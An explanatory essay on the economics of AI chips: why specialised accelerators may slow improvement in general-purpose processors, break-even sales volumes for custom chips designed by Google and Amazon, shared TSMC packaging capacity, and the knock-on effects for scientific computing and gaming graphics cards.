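Thompson and Spanuth (2021) described in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* how specialised chips could slow the improvement of general-purpose ones. For decades, general-purpose chips improved because almost everyone bought them. Each improvement attracted more users, whose purchases paid for the next one. If some users switch to specialised chips, fewer remain to pay for improving general-purpose ones. Those then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch.

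Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a company must sell to recover the design cost before ordinary processors catch up. If the specialised chip was twice as fast as an ordinary processor, the company had to sell about a million when ordinary processors were improving by 48% a year, but only 81,000 once the improvement had slowed to 8% a year. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

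AI companies easily reach the lower numbers. In October 2025, Amazon said that Project Rainier, a group of data centres it built for Anthropic, had almost 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The same month, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

But the alternative to these chips is an Nvidia GPU, and GPUs have been improving at close to the faster rate in Thompson and Spanuth's example. By their calculation, a chip twice as fast as a GPU would still need sales of about a million units, which only the largest companies can reach.

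Nvidia's prices give those companies another reason to design their own chips. Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and Nvidia sells it for $40,000, a gross profit of $30,000. A cloud company spends $1 billion designing an equally good chip, which also costs $10,000 to make, and pays an outside partner another $10,000 per chip for help. It saves $20,000 on each chip and recovers the design cost after 50,000 chips. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's partner and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's.

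So far, the companies have split up chip design much more than manufacturing. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* forecasts that TSMC will be able to package more than 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Nvidia's GPUs will share that capacity with chips designed by Google, Amazon and Meta. All four companies help pay for the same factories, and engineers can apply lessons from one customer's chips to another's. Competition from the other three companies' chips might also force Nvidia to lower its prices. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share, its finance chief avoided the question.

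The split is more serious for people whose needs differ from those of AI companies. Nvidia's B300, for example, is far slower than the older H100 at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, because its designers prioritized the shorter number formats that AI uses. A weather laboratory doesn't buy enough chips to justify designing its own.

Leon reports that supply problems could also delay Nvidia's next gaming cards until 2028, and UDN reports that AI chips now account for most of the growth in demand for GDDR7, the memory in the current cards. Although AI companies are making the current cards harder to buy, they are also helping to pay for the research behind them, because the cards use the same Blackwell family of designs as many of Nvidia's AI chips.
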